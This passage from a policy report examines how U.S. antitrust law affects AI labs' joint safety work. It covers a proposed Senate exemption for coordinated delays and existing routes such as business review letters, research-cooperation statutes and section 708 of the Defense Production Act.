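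There is less evidence that antitrust law has stopped much cooperation so far. The labs already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, have tested one another's models and recently withheld a discovery together. Felstead himself expects most joint testing and information sharing to survive a challenge. Miller, a practising lawyer, likewise says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle mainly to agreements about release dates and speed, which would also hurt customers most if the labs were insincere.

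### What the proposed exemption would cover

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, are sponsoring the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which has been before Congress since the summer. The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance about serious AI security risks, which include AI help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and AI that dangerously improves itself. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, as long as they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

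A lab that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce those risks. The bill allows only an "insubstantial" part of the action to serve another purpose. Since a slowdown also saves money, a plaintiff could argue that a pacing agreement fails this test. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a joint delay that was likely to increase the overall danger, for example by letting a careless foreign developer take the lead.

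The bill protects joint promises more than their enforcement. The part on exchanging information expressly does not permit boycotts. The part on joint delays does not mention them, but it covers agreements to limit AI for safety's sake, and a court might not regard expelling a lab from an industry body as such an agreement. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists boycotts among the bill's limits without distinguishing between the two parts. Labs could therefore gain the right to agree on a limit and still be unsure whether they could jointly punish a member that exceeded it.

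The Justice Department would also have to keep the labs' notice secret. Unless the labs published the terms themselves, customers, staff and most evaluators would not know what they had promised and could not react to a breach.

Google and the advocacy group Encode AI support the bill. In a statement released by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), a Google executive said the bill would give the industry "clear rules of the road". Representative Bob Latta offered a slightly narrower amendment in June (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It covers exchanging information to coordinate a delay, whereas the Senate text expressly covers an agreement to delay.

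The bill's prospects are doubtful. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action since the bill's introduction on 23 July. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, but it does not appear to have become law. Any bill that does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

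### Routes that already exist

Labs that do not want to wait for Congress have several other options, none of which fully protects a private agreement to slow down.

| Route | What it covers | What protection it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A specific plan that the labs submit to the Justice Department | The department says whether it currently intends to sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing under a contract | The rule of reason applies, and labs that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss |
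| Standards body | Writing technical standards | The same law protects the body, but not the companies that take part |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exchanging information about cyber threats | An exemption for as long as the law is in force |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Voluntary agreements for national defence that the president has approved | A defence against antitrust claims |

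Requesting a business review letter from the Justice Department is the most direct way for labs to find out what the government thinks of a particular pause. The department can say it does not currently intend to sue, say it will sue, or decline to answer. Felstead suggests labs may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off. Even a favourable reply would not bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or the department's later leaders.

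The research statute suits shared red-teaming and common benchmarks. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a participant's products, so a joint pause would probably fall outside it. Felstead proposes that Congress add an exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

A standards body could define an adequate safety test, and each lab could then decide for itself whether to use it. One of the Chamber's experts thought this might be enough to avoid antitrust liability. That protection would not cover labs that agreed with each other to boycott anyone who failed the test.

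The cybersecurity law is useful for threat intelligence, but Legis1 reports that Congress had extended it only until 30 September 2026, so labs would need to check that it is still in force. Section 708 could in principle cover much more, including a slowdown, but it requires the approval of a president whose administration has ridiculed the idea. Trump's signature on the White House Accord does not replace that approval, because the Supreme Court held in 1940, in a case about oil companies, that informal encouragement from officials does not make an illegal agreement legal. The Accord itself carries little antitrust risk because it commits the companies to controls and audits without limiting what they sell.

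Agency guidance would reduce the remaining uncertainty. From 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department had guidelines on cooperation between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements that were very unlikely to do harm. One safety zone covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. A collaboration among most of the frontier labs might well have failed that test. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.

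In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work. The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines since. The Chamber published its experts' views on 17 November. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance or a prompt business review letter would be useful.

Labs can act in parallel without agreeing. Each can announce its own limit, admit its own evaluators, read what evaluators publish about its rivals and decide alone whether to continue. Under *Twombly*, such parallel conduct is not enough to prove a conspiracy, even if every lab ends up at the same speed because each fears what the others would do. But labs that met regularly to settle disputes about speed, as the sugar refiners did about discounts, would find it much harder to convince a court that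 each had decided alone.
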